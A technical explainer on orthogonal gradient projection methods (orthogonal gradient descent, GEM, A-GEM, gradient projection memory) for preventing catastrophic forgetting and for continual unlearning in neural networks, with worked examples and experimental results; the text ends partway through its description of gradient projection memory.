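# Orthogonal gradient projection: protecting what a neural network has learned while it trains further

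## How further training overwrites old learning, and how projection prevents it

Researchers developed orthogonal gradient projection to protect neural networks from catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Training changes a network in many small steps. Before each step, the method removes the part of the change that would disturb a chosen set of directions, then applies the rest. Researchers first tried it on small image classifiers and later on large language models, mostly for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of data.

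### Weights, layers and gradients

A neural network takes in an image or a piece of text as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of adjustable numbers, called its weights, and adds up the products. It then usually applies a simple non-linear function, such as setting negative results to zero. The list of numbers that a layer receives or produces for a given input is called an activation. You can picture an activation as an arrow. Two numbers define an arrow in a plane, and the several thousand numbers in a language model's activation define one in a space with that many dimensions.

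Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on the training examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that show how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight slightly against its slope, then recomputes the slopes and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the steps.

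*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) points out that the gradient in this procedure depends only on the current batch of examples. Once the old examples are no longer in the training data, nothing prevents a step that ruins the network's answers to them. Researchers have known about this forgetting since 1989, when a small network that had learned the sums with 1 (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1) failed them after a single round of training on the sums with 2.

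The damage may be avoidable. Many different settings of the weights give the same performance, so Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that a large network probably has a good solution for the new task close to its solution for the old one. Plain gradient descent has nothing to steer it toward that solution.

### Why a step on one example changes the response to others

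Take a single layer without the non-linear function. It receives an input x, has weights W and produces Wx, where the training example asks for t. Let the loss be half the squared error, ½‖Wx − t‖², and write δ for the error Wx − t. The weight in row i and column j multiplies the j-th input number and feeds the i-th output. Raise that weight slightly and output i rises in proportion to xⱼ, so the loss rises in proportion to δᵢxⱼ. Every weight's slope is the error at its output end times the activation at its input end, and the whole table of slopes is the outer product

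gradient = δxᵀ.

Saha, Garg and Roy derive this form in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) and note that it also holds for layers inside a deep network and for other losses. The only change is that δ becomes the error signal passed back from the later layers. The gradient for a batch of examples is a sum of such products.

Now see what one step does to a different input x′. With learning rate η, the step changes W by −ηδxᵀ, so the layer's response to x′ changes by

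−ηδ(x · x′).

The dot product x · x′ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. It measures how much the two arrows overlap. It is zero when they are at right angles and, for given lengths, largest when they point the same way. So a step on a new example changes the response to every old input that overlaps with the new one, but not to old inputs perpendicular to it.

Real activations overlap a good deal. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, built a small memory model in which the inputs for all facts share one component. Training on new facts pushed the internal states of all the old facts in the same direction, and recall collapsed for those whose answers lay elsewhere in the vocabulary. They saw a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, after fine-tuning it on facts about invented people. Subtracting the strongest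 direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts, while subtracting a random direction of the same size made no difference.

That result suggests "overwrites" may be too strong a word, since facts that return so easily were still in the network. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in a different experiment, described in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small language models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in the sequences they generated, but they could still interpret those rules in a given sequence and predict what followed. That ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training. A model that had learned two languages and then trained on one behaved in much the same way. Forgetting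 therefore seems to combine a fast loss of access to what the network has stored with a slow loss of the stored information itself. In a single linear layer, projection prevents both, because the layer's response to a protected input does not change.

### Subspaces, projections and null spaces

The formula above shows that the harmless changes are those at right angles to the old inputs. Some terms from linear algebra make this precise.

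A subspace is everything one can reach from a given set of arrows by stretching them and adding them together. One arrow gives a line through the origin, and two arrows that point different ways give a plane. The protected subspace is the set of directions that later updates may not touch. Orthogonal projection, as the term is used here, removes from a vector its component inside a subspace, so that what remains is at right angles to it. For a single protected direction v, the component of a gradient g along v is

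((g · v) / (v · v)) v,

and the projected gradient is g minus that. With several protected directions at right angles to one another, one subtracts the component along each.

The null space of a set of stored activations contains every direction in which those activations have no component. If a layer receives 1,000 numbers and the old activations occupy 300 dimensions, the null space has the other 700. An update confined to the null space has a dot product of zero with every stored activation, so it doesn't change the layer's response to them. Palit and colleagues in effect applied this to their small model after training, by removing the part of the weight change that acted on the shared component of the inputs, and recall of the hidden facts returned almost entirely.

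Measured activations seldom leave an exact null space, because nearly every direction has a small component of some activation along it. The usual tool for finding an approximate one is singular value decomposition, which takes a table of stored activations and returns a list of perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the activations' squared size lies along each. Given a thousand activations that all lie close to one plane, it returns two directions with large values and many with values near zero. One can then protect the directions at the top of the list and treat the rest as an approximate null space, in which the network is free to learn. How many directions to protect is a judgement, since protecting more of them preserves old learning better but leaves less room for new learning.

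Methods differ in what they store. Orthogonal gradient descent stores gradients of the network's outputs, the related A-GEM uses gradients of the loss on old examples, and gradient projection memory stores the main directions of each layer's inputs.

### An example with two weights

A simple example is a layer with two weights, (2, 0), and one output. The old input is (1, 0), for which the layer correctly gives 2. The new input is (0.6, 0.8), with a target of 3. The layer currently gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2, so the error is −1.8, and the gradient is −1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.08, −1.44).

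With a learning rate of 1, the ordinary step subtracts the whole gradient. The weights become (3.08, 1.44), which fits the new target exactly but moves the old output from 2 to 3.08. The projected step first removes the gradient's component along (1, 0), leaving (0, −1.44). Subtracting this makes the weights (2, 1.44).

| | Weights | Old output (correct: 2) | New output (target: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
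| Before training | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.2 |
| One ordinary step | (3.08, 1.44) | 3.08 | 3 |
| One projected step | (2, 1.44) | 2 | 2.352 |
| Many projected steps | (2, 2.25) | 2 | 3 |

The projected step covers 1.152 of the 1.8 that separated the new output from its target, or 64%. That figure is the squared sine of the angle between the two inputs (the cosine is 0.6 and the sine 0.8). Each further step closes 64% of the remaining gap, and training converges on (2, 2.25), where both answers are right. In this example, protection only slows training. The slowdown grows quickly as the angle between the inputs shrinks, and at 10 degrees a projected step would close only about 3% of the gap.

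If the two inputs are parallel, the projected gradient is zero and the network can't learn anything from the new example. For instance, if the new example were the old input (1, 0) with a target of 3, the weights would stay at (2, 0). No weights can produce both 2 and 3 for the same input, so any method would have to give up one of the answers, and projection always keeps the old one.

*The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) proves the general version for linear regression, the setting of this example. Projected training converges to the best fit for the new task among the weights that already solve the old ones. If some weights solve every task, it finds such a solution. If the solutions of the old and new tasks form parallel sets that never meet, the weights stay in the old set and the model never learns the new task. Deep networks are not linear, so these results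 are only a guide to how they behave.

### Replay and weight penalties

Replay, one of the two main alternatives to projection, mixes old examples into the new training data. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) lists it among the most commonly used methods. But the original training data of most language models is partly or wholly proprietary, as *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) notes. Marek, Cho and colleagues found in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) that text generated by the model itself can replace the old data and nearly eliminate forgetting, unless the model has little spare capacity.

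Weight penalties add a term to the loss that grows as important weights move away from their old values. In the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare this term to a spring on each weight, stiffer for the weights that matter most to the old task. Estimating that importance takes a lot of computing resources, too many to be practical for large language models according to *FOREVER* (2026).

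*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) distinguishes replay and weight penalties, which change the loss, from projection, which changes only the path that training takes. The two-weight example shows why the path matters. Suppose we replay the old input alongside the new one and add the two losses. The old error starts at zero, so the old example contributes nothing to the gradient, and the first step is the same as it would be without replay. That step moves the old output to 3.08. The second step brings it back to 2, and after some smaller swings training settles on the same (2, 2.25). A weight penalty has the same weakness, because its gradient is zero until the weights move.

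Hess and colleagues saw this dip in real networks. They trained an image classifier on five tasks in turn, each time including all the data from earlier tasks, and accuracy on the first task still fell sharply at each switch before recovering. They also point out that projection confines each new task to a smaller space than the last, prevents later training from improving the old tasks, and works poorly when the inputs of different tasks overlap heavily. In pre-registered experiments, they combined replay with a form of gradient projection and found no clear and consistent benefit.

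### Measuring what a network forgets

Most of the research on projection reports two numbers, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined. A network trains on T tasks in order, and after each one the researchers test it on all of them. Write R(i, j) for the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Then

average accuracy = the mean of R(T, j) over all T tasks,

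backward transfer = the mean of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over the first T − 1 tasks.

Average accuracy measures how well the network performs at the end of training. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks after later training, so a negative value means forgetting and a positive value means that later training improved performance on those tasks.

Neither average accuracy nor backward transfer is much use alone. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, a network learned 20 tasks, each to recognise handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With five passes over each task's data, ordinary training ended with an average accuracy of 0.43 and a backward transfer of −0.40. Training on the same data in shuffled order gave an average accuracy of 0.89, so most of the loss came from learning the tasks in sequence. Twenty separate small networks, one per task, had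 a backward transfer of zero but an average accuracy of only 0.67. A method can therefore avoid forgetting simply because it learns very little. Recent work on language models still uses backward transfer. For example, *From Weights to Features* (2026) reports a value of −0.176 for elastic weight consolidation in one comparison.

Average scores can also hide forgetting, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that remembering one fact does not make up for losing another, so they count the questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right. They also correct for guessing, since a model that guessed at random both before and after training would appear to "forget" a quarter of yes-or-no questions. Across almost 30 combinations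 of commonly used models and training methods, they mostly found low to moderate forgetting, well below what the research literature had led them to expect. The task sequences researchers usually use to test projection are probably harsher than the training most language models go through.

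## Projecting against stored gradients: orthogonal gradient descent, GEM and A-GEM

In a single linear layer, the directions to protect are the old inputs. A deep network's output depends on the weights of all its layers, so one family of methods treats those weights as a single long vector, w, and works out which changes to w would change the network's behavior on old examples. Orthogonal gradient descent (2019) holds the network's outputs on those examples fixed. GEM (2017) and A-GEM (2018) only stop the loss on old examples from rising, which is a looser constraint.

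### Orthogonal gradient descent step by step

Farajtabar and colleagues designed their method for classifiers, networks that give every possible class a score and pick the class with the highest. Write fₖ(x; w) for the score of class k on input x. The output gradient ∇fₖ(x; w) lists how fast that score rises with each weight, so a small change Δw to the weights changes the score by about

∇fₖ(x; w) · Δw.

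The score changes fastest when the weights move along the output gradient, and very small steps at right angles to that gradient leave the score unchanged. In the two-weight example above, the output gradient for the old input (1, 0) is also (1, 0), so the method reduces to the projection shown there.

1. Train on the first task in the ordinary way.
2. Take a sample of its training examples, usually 200, and compute for each one the output gradient of the correct class's score.
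3. Turn these gradients into perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, and so on, which span the protected subspace.
4. On the next task, compute the loss gradient g of each batch, subtract its component along every stored direction, and take the step with what remains: g̃ = g − Σᵢ ((g · vᵢ) / (vᵢ · vᵢ)) vᵢ.
5. When that task ends, add its own output gradients to the collection and carry on.

Step 3 uses the Gram–Schmidt procedure. It keeps the first gradient as v₁, subtracts from the second its component along v₁ to get v₂, subtracts from the third its components along v₁ and v₂, and so on. If the stored gradients were not made orthogonal first, step 4 would subtract their shared parts more than once. Suppose the stored gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 1). They span the plane, so a new gradient of (1, 0) should shrink to zero. Subtracting its components along the two original gradients would instead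 give (−0.5, −0.5), which points partly against the new gradient.

The projected step still reduces the loss on the new task. The gradient g is the sum of g̃ and the removed part, which are orthogonal, so g · g̃ = ‖g̃‖². A step of −ηg̃ therefore changes the new loss by about −η‖g̃‖², which is negative unless the whole gradient lies inside the protected subspace.

### Why the method stores output gradients

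The loss gradient would seem the more natural thing to store, since training computes it anyway. The trouble is that it vanishes on examples the network has learned well. For the usual classification loss, the chain rule gives

loss gradient = Σₖ (aₖ − yₖ) ∇fₖ(x; w),

where aₖ is the probability that the network assigns to class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, none of the factors in front of the output gradients is larger than 0.01. Replay ran into the same problem in the two-weight example, where the old answer starts out exactly right and its loss gradient is (0, 0). The output gradient, (1, 0), doesn't depend on the error at all.

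A classifier with ten classes has ten output gradients for every example. Farajtabar and colleagues compared storing all ten, storing the gradient of the average score, and storing only the gradient of the correct class's score. They trained on two tasks of rotated digits in turn, then measured accuracy on the first. With 200 stored gradients, accuracy was 79.9% for all ten, 75.5% for the average and 82.9% for the correct class. With 2,000, the figures rose to 86.6%, 77.7% and 87.1%. Storing only the correct class's gradient probably does best because the same storage covers ten times as many examples as storing all ten. But it protects each example less completely, since even if the correct class's score stays fixed, a wrong class's score can rise above it and change the answer.

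### Why the protection is only local

The output of a deep network is not a linear function of its weights, so its output gradients change as the weights move. A very small network shows what follows. It multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂, so that f(x) = w₁w₂x. The weights are (1, 2), and the old input is 1, for which the output is 2. The output gradient is (w₂, w₁) = (2, 1), which leaves (1, −2) and its opposite as the only permitted directions. Moving the weights by s times (1, −2) gives an output of

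(1 + s)(2 − 2s) = 2 − 2s².

The projection removes the part of the change proportional to s, as intended, but the part proportional to s² remains. At s = 0.1 the output is 1.98, and at s = 0.5 it is 1.5.

Smaller steps alone don't fix this. Ten steps of 0.05 times (1, −2) also leave the output at 1.5, because the true output gradient changed direction as the weights moved and the stored one did not. Recomputing the output gradient before each of the ten steps, while keeping the step length the same, would leave the output at about 1.94. So leakage, the change to protected behaviour that a projected update still causes, comes here from both steps that are too long and stored gradients that are out of date.

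Orthogonal gradient descent can't recompute its stored gradients, because it discards the old data. Like Kirkpatrick and colleagues, Farajtabar and colleagues assume that a large network has a good solution for both tasks close by, so the gradients should change little on the way there. They also kept the learning rate low, at 0.001, because they found that the method got worse at higher rates and sometimes fell behind A-GEM.

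Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, turned this intuition into a theorem about extremely wide networks. As the layers of a network grow wider, its output gradients change less and less during training, and in the limit of infinite width it behaves exactly like its linear approximation around the starting weights w₀:

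f(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀).

Theorists call this the neural-tangent-kernel regime. The kernel is the dot product of the output gradients of two inputs, ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′). Like x · x′ in the single layer, it measures how much a step on one example changes the output for another.

The theorem covers any number of later tasks. If the output gradient of an old training example is in memory, the network's output on that example stays exactly as it was at the end of the example's own task. The last term in the formula can't change because every later step is at right angles to the stored gradient, which remains accurate as the weights change. Protecting every old training example this way requires unlimited memory. For examples the network has never seen, Bennani and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the error, though unlike their bound for ordinary training, it has no forgetting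 term.

They then measured how far real networks depart from the theory by comparing the standard method with a version that saves some old examples and recomputes their output gradients after each task. Recomputing cut average forgetting from 9.7 to 6.0 percentage points over 15 tasks of digits with shuffled pixels, and from 17.8 to 8.6 over 15 tasks of rotated digits. These networks had only about two weights per training example. In two tests on photographs, the networks had 28 and 1,166 weights per example, and recomputing made no difference, as the theory would predict. But forgetting was still about 21 and 13 points in those tests. Stale gradients can't explain that loss, which more likely occurred because most old examples had no gradient in memory.

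### GEM: no old task may get worse

Holding outputs fixed also prevents them from improving. GEM, short for gradient episodic memory, leaves that possibility open. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato keep some examples from each old task and, at every step of training on a new one, use them to compute a loss gradient gₖ for each old task k at the current weights. A step of −ηg changes the loss on old task k by about −η(g · gₖ). If g · gₖ is zero or positive for every old task, no old loss should rise and GEM takes the ordinary step. If any of them is negative, it replaces g with the nearest vector that satisfies all the conditions:

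minimise ½‖g − g̃‖², subject to g̃ · gₖ ≥ 0 for every old task k.

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared quantity to minimise and linear conditions to satisfy. In this form it has one unknown for each weight, about 1.1 million in one of their networks. An equivalent form has one unknown for each old task. The solution always equals g plus some amount of each old gradient,

g̃ = g + v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + …, with every vₖ ≥ 0,

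and the right amounts are those that make the result as short as possible. With 20 tasks, GEM never has to find more than 19 numbers. The expensive part is computing the old gradients, which takes a separate backward pass through the network for every old task at every step.

The reasoning assumes that steps are short enough for the loss to behave linearly, and that the stored examples are typical of their tasks. Under those conditions, GEM did very well on the 20 tasks of rotated digits. After one pass over the data, it reached an average accuracy of 0.86 with a backward transfer of +0.05, which means that later training improved accuracy on the earlier tasks. After five passes, it matched the 0.89 that the network reached on shuffled data. The memory helped a lot, since it held 5,120 examples, about a quarter of the training data. On 20 tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs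 in 100 classes, average accuracy fell from 0.654 with 5,120 stored examples to 0.487 with 200.

GEM's gradients stay current because it recomputes them, but they are loss gradients, so they vanish on well-learned examples. In the two-weight example with a learning rate of 0.1, the old answer is exactly right, so its loss gradient is zero and there is no conflict for GEM to detect. GEM therefore takes the ordinary step, which moves the old output from 2 to 2.108. The old example now has a loss gradient that conflicts with the new one, and GEM projects every step from then on. Training fits the new example perfectly and leaves the old output at 2.108, because GEM prevents further damage but does not repair the damage from the first step. At a learning rate of 1, the first step fits the new example completely, so training stops with the old output at 3.08, exactly as it would without protection.

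### A-GEM: one condition instead of many

GEM gets slower with every task. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced its separate conditions with a single one on the average. At each step, A-GEM (averaged GEM) draws a random batch of stored examples from all the old tasks together and computes one reference gradient, g_ref. If g · g_ref is zero or positive, it takes the ordinary step. Only if the two conflict does it project:

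g̃ = g − ((g · g_ref) / (g_ref · g_ref)) g_ref.

A-GEM's quadratic program has only one constraint, so it needs no solver. When g conflicts with g_ref, the nearest acceptable vector is orthogonal to g_ref, so A-GEM subtracts the component of g along g_ref. Orthogonal gradient descent uses the same formula for a single protected direction, but it removes the component whatever its sign, while A-GEM keeps it when it would help the old tasks.

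Chaudhry and colleagues say A-GEM is about 100 times faster than GEM and uses about 10 times less memory. The speedup in their own timings is smaller. A-GEM took 477 seconds against GEM's 3,442 on shuffled digits (about 7 times faster) and 449 against 5,238 on CIFAR-100 (about 12 times faster). A-GEM also has to correct the gradient less often. As the tasks accumulated, at least one of GEM's conditions failed at nearly every step, while A-GEM's single condition failed at a much lower and fairly steady rate.

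### What each guarantee permits

To first order, orthogonal gradient descent keeps the output on each stored example unchanged, GEM stops the loss on each old task from rising, and A-GEM stops the average loss over old tasks from rising. Under A-GEM, the loss on one old task can therefore rise if the losses on others fall enough to offset it.

Suppose a network with two weights has two old tasks, A and B. The loss gradient is (3, 0) for task A and (−1, 0.5) for task B, so the average is (1, 0.25). The new task's gradient is (1, 0), and the learning rate is 0.1. A-GEM computes (1, 0) · (1, 0.25) = 1, finds no conflict and takes the ordinary step. GEM checks each task separately. It finds no conflict with task A, but (1, 0) · (−1, 0.5) = −1, so it adds 0.8 times task B's gradient to the new task's gradient. The result, (0.2, 0.4), is at right angles to task B's gradient. If orthogonal gradient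 descent had stored one output gradient along each of the two old directions, it could not change the weights, because those directions span the plane. To first order, the losses change as follows.

| | New task | Old task A | Old task B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | −0.10 | −0.30 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| GEM | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Orthogonal gradient descent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

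In this step, A-GEM improves performance on the new task five times as much as GEM does. It also improves average performance on the old tasks more, but it makes task B worse. If this repeated over many steps, the network could forget task B while the average still looked good.

GEM and A-GEM differ in performance mainly on the stored examples. Chaudhry and colleagues compared the two on 17 tasks from CIFAR-100, after using three others to choose the training settings. On the stored examples, the worst-affected task lost 5 percentage points of accuracy under GEM and 15 under A-GEM. On test images the drops were 14 and 15 points, and A-GEM had slightly better average accuracy (62.3% against 61.2%). GEM's stricter condition on a few dozen stored images per task evidently gives little extra protection to the rest of the task. Chaudhry and colleagues also tried checking one randomly chosen old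 task at each step, which took little compute, like A-GEM, but reached only 56.2%.

### Five tasks of shuffled digits

Farajtabar and colleagues compared their method with A-GEM on permuted MNIST, a standard test built from images of handwritten digits. Each task applies one fixed, random rearrangement of the pixels to every image, so the tasks are equally difficult but the network can't reuse what it has learned about the positions of strokes. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on five tasks in turn, with five passes over each. The table gives its accuracy on all five tasks after training, averaged over five runs. Joint training, which mixes in all the data from earlier tasks, is an approximate upper limit.

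| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 93.2% | 91.5% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 88.4% |
| A-GEM | 85.5% | 87.0% | 89.6% | 91.2% | 93.9% |
| Orthogonal gradient descent | 79.5% | 88.9% | 89.6% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 64.5% | 77.1% | 80.4% | 87.9% | 93.0% |
| Plain training | 60.6% | 77.6% | 79.9% | 87.7% | 92.4% |

On the first task, plain training ends 33 points below joint training. Orthogonal gradient descent recovers 19 of those points and A-GEM 25. The two are nearly level on the later tasks, which suggests that the first task suffers from having the oldest gradients. The improvement that Bennani and colleagues got by recomputing gradients on a longer version of the same test supports that reading. (Joint training does worst on the fifth task because it spreads the same number of steps over all the data, and so sees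 fewer examples of the newest task.)

The ranking of the methods depends on the tasks. When each task was to tell two digits apart and had its own output layer, orthogonal gradient descent kept 98.6% accuracy on the first task, against 92.9% for A-GEM and 88.2% for plain training, and came close to joint training throughout. It was also slightly ahead on most of the rotated-digit tasks. Every method did badly when the tasks were very dissimilar, for instance when the rotations exceeded 90 degrees.

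GEM and A-GEM keep old examples and compute gradients on them, so they could simply train on those examples as well. *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compares projection with training on the old examples by writing every step as a weighted sum of the new task's gradient and the old one. In both GEM and A-GEM, the weight on the new gradient is always 1, regardless of how well the network is doing on either task. In A-GEM, the weight on the old gradient is zero unless the two gradients conflict, and then it is just large enough to cancel the conflict.

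Guo and colleagues instead let the weights on the old and new gradients depend on the losses. In their simpler scheme, the old gradient gets more weight as the old loss grows relative to the new one, and once the new loss is small enough, the network trains on the stored examples alone. That would correct the error that GEM leaves in the two-weight example. Their other scheme, which rotates the new gradient toward the old one by an angle that depends on the two losses, reached 91.2% on shuffled digits and 66.1% on CIFAR-100, against 89.1% and 62.3% for A-GEM. So if old examples are available, it seems better to learn from them than merely to avoid raising the loss on them. Hess and colleagues likewise found that adding projection to replay brought no consistent benefit. The case for projection is strongest when the old data are gone, and of these methods only orthogonal gradient descent works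 without them.

### Storage, and projecting only some of the time

Orthogonal gradient descent needs a lot of storage to achieve this independence. The network in the shuffled-digit test has about 90,000 weights, so every stored gradient is a list of 90,000 numbers, whereas the image it came from has 784. At four bytes per number, 200 gradients take about 72 MB, which is 200 times the size of the network, and each new task adds another 72 MB. For a language model with a billion weights at two bytes each, a single gradient takes 2 GB, and 200 of them take 400 GB per task. Storage demands already forced Bennani and colleagues to use smaller networks than usual for their photograph tests.

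GEM and A-GEM store examples, which are small, but they also need working memory for gradients during each step. GEM holds one full gradient for every old task at once, while A-GEM holds only two, however many tasks there have been.

Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, tried to reduce the storage by selecting which gradients to keep and when to project. Their method compares each new gradient with a random sample of the stored ones and finds the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If the highest similarity is above a threshold, which they varied between 0.80 and 0.95, the method takes the ordinary step. If it is below zero, the method skips the step. Otherwise, it projects the new gradient. The method also does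 not store gradients that resemble those already in memory.

On five tasks of shuffled digits, this method used 155 MB, compared with 7,278 MB for orthogonal gradient descent. Given the size of the network, that is about 65 stored gradients compared with about 3,060. The comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because 3,060 is three times as many gradients as Farajtabar and colleagues would have kept for five tasks. The new method's average accuracy was between 76.1% and 78.9%, depending on the threshold, compared with 79.3% for orthogonal gradient descent.

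The accuracy figures are hard to interpret, though. In the three-task version, plain training averaged 80.3%, orthogonal gradient descent 80.1% and selective projection 79.4%, so projection gave no overall gain to preserve. A method that penalises changes to important weights averaged more than 94%.

The rule for taking an ordinary step also has a flaw. Singh and colleagues argue that the step is safe if the highest similarity is positive, but that only shows the new gradient agrees with at least one stored gradient. In the example with two old tasks, the new gradient (1, 0) has a similarity of 1 to task A's gradient, so the method would take the ordinary step and task B would get worse, just as it does under A-GEM.

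### Repeated unlearning in language models

Researchers have recently applied gradient projection to unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge, such as private or copyrighted text, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Projection protects the model's other knowledge during the removal. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (2025) does this for a single deletion by keeping the update at right angles to the loss gradients of data the model should retain.

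If deletion requests keep arriving, earlier deletions need protection too, because a later update may bring back what the model had forgotten. *Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning*, presented at ICLR 2026, introduced Orthogonal Negative Preference Optimization. It builds on negative preference optimization, which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely than a fixed reference copy of the model does. The new method stores gradients from each request and projects later updates away from the low-dimensional subspace those gradients span. On TOFU, a test that asks a model to forget facts about invented authors, it balanced forgetting and general usefulness better than ordinary negative preference optimization or simply raising the loss on the unwanted text.

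Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, explain why a two-sided constraint suits continual unlearning. Reversing an earlier deletion is bad, but so is pushing it further, which damages the rest of the model for no benefit. They therefore want the earlier unlearning losses to stay where they are. GEM's condition would stop those losses from rising but let them fall without limit.

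They also don't store gradients. In a layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, one gradient has nearly 17 million entries. Each gradient is a sum of products of an error and an input, so an update that doesn't change the layer's outputs for old inputs is at right angles to all the old gradients. Storing the main directions of those inputs is therefore enough, and each direction takes only 2,048 numbers. This is gradient projection memory, applied to the text of earlier deletion requests.

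The guarantee can also hold for steps of any size. If the stored directions cover every input that an example sends to every layer, and training changes only these layers' weights, then the network's output on that example stays exactly the same. This requires the actual weight change to be perpendicular to the stored directions, and language-model training usually breaks that condition. The common optimizer Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. In the small network with weights w₁ and w₂, the projected gradient (1, −2) is perpendicular to the stored gradient (2, 1), but Adam's first step would turn it into roughly (1, −1), which is not. One remedy is to project after Adam's rescaling. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* instead defines perpendicularity in a geometry that accounts for the optimizer.

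In their experiments, Belieni and colleagues projected before Adam's rescaling and kept at most 256 directions per request, so the protection was approximate. It still preserved much more of the model's usefulness under the cruder unlearning methods. They trained a one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, which started with a usefulness score of 0.599, to forget ten invented authors in five successive requests. Raising the loss on the unwanted answers lowered the score to 0.159 by the fifth request without projection and to 0.461 with it. Negative preference optimization ended at 0.496 without projection and 0.532 with it, and the model with projection had forgotten slightly more.

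In the three-billion-weight version, projection raised the final score for negative preference optimization from 0.456 to 0.571, but it also raised the overlap between the model's answers about the deleted authors and the original answers from 0.21 to 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1. The results come from a single run of each method, and Belieni and colleagues did not test whether further training or an attack could recover the deleted facts.

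## Projecting against the inputs of each layer: gradient projection memory

Gradient projection memory and two related methods, orthogonal weight modification and Adam-NSCL, protect each layer separately. They store information about the layer's input activations and keep its weight updates orthogonal to those activations. Because a layer's gradients are products of errors and inputs, these updates are also orthogonal to all the old gradients.

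Gradient projection memory takes far less storage than keeping gradients of the whole network. It also removes the main weakness of orthogonal gradient descent, because its protection doesn't depend on small steps.

### Why the size of the step stops mattering

Take an old image and call the activation that enters layer l xₗ. Suppose training changes the weights of each layer from Wₗ to Wₗ + ΔWₗ, and that every change satisfies

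ΔWₗxₗ = 0.

The first layer receives the image itself, which training can't alter. Its response is (W₁ + ΔW₁)x₁ = W₁x₁ + 0, the same as before. The non-linear function therefore produces the same activation, so the second layer also receives the same input as before. The change to the second layer's weights has no effect on that input, so it passes the same activation to the third layer, and so on up to the output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) state this as a lemma in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* and extend it to any number of later tasks.

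The argument involves no approximation. If ΔW gives zero for an old input, so does a hundred times ΔW. The stored directions also stay accurate because the old activations don't change. Directions measured after the first task still describe those activations after the tenth, whereas the gradients that orthogonal gradient descent stores go out of date as the weights move. In experiments on shuffled digits, Saha and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, ten times the rate they used for orthogonal gradient descent.

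The layer-by-layer condition is stricter than it needs to be because it fixes the activations between layers as well as the output. In the small network that computes w₁w₂x, with weights (1, 2) and an old input of 1, each layer receives a single number. The old input uses that one dimension, so neither weight may change, even though weights of (2, 1) would also give an output of 2.

Protecting one input direction also restricts the weights more than storing one output gradient, which removes only one of the dimensions in which the whole network's weights can move. In a layer with 784 inputs and 100 outputs, protecting an input direction fixes one combination of weights for each output, so it removes 100 of the layer's 78,400 dimensions.

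### What the guarantee requires

The stored directions must span the old activations completely. If they capture only most of each activation, the first layer's response shifts a little, and the second layer then receives an input slightly different from the one used to compute its stored directions. The second layer can add its own error, so errors can build up with depth.

The stored directions must also represent inputs that the method never sampled. For the shuffled-digit tasks, Saha and colleagues computed the directions from 300 of each task's 54,000 training images. If an image from an earlier task has a component that none of those 300 images shared, the method does not protect the network's response to that component.

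The projection must cover every layer that later training changes, because a change in one layer alters the inputs to every layer after it. A final layer that only one task uses doesn't need projection. In most of their experiments, Saha and colleagues gave each task its own output layer and left it unconstrained.

A network may also have trainable parameters besides its weights. A bias adds a constant to a layer's output, and batch normalisation applies a learned scale and shift to activations. Changing any of these parameters would alter old activations even if every weight update were orthogonal to them. Saha and colleagues left out biases, learned the normalisation parameters on the first task and reused them for all later tasks.

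### Gradient projection memory step by step

The network learns its first task as usual. Saha and colleagues then pass a random sample of training examples through it (100 to 300 in their experiments) and record the activations that enter each layer. For a fully connected layer, each example contributes one input. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and multiplies it by one patch at a time, so each patch counts as an input.

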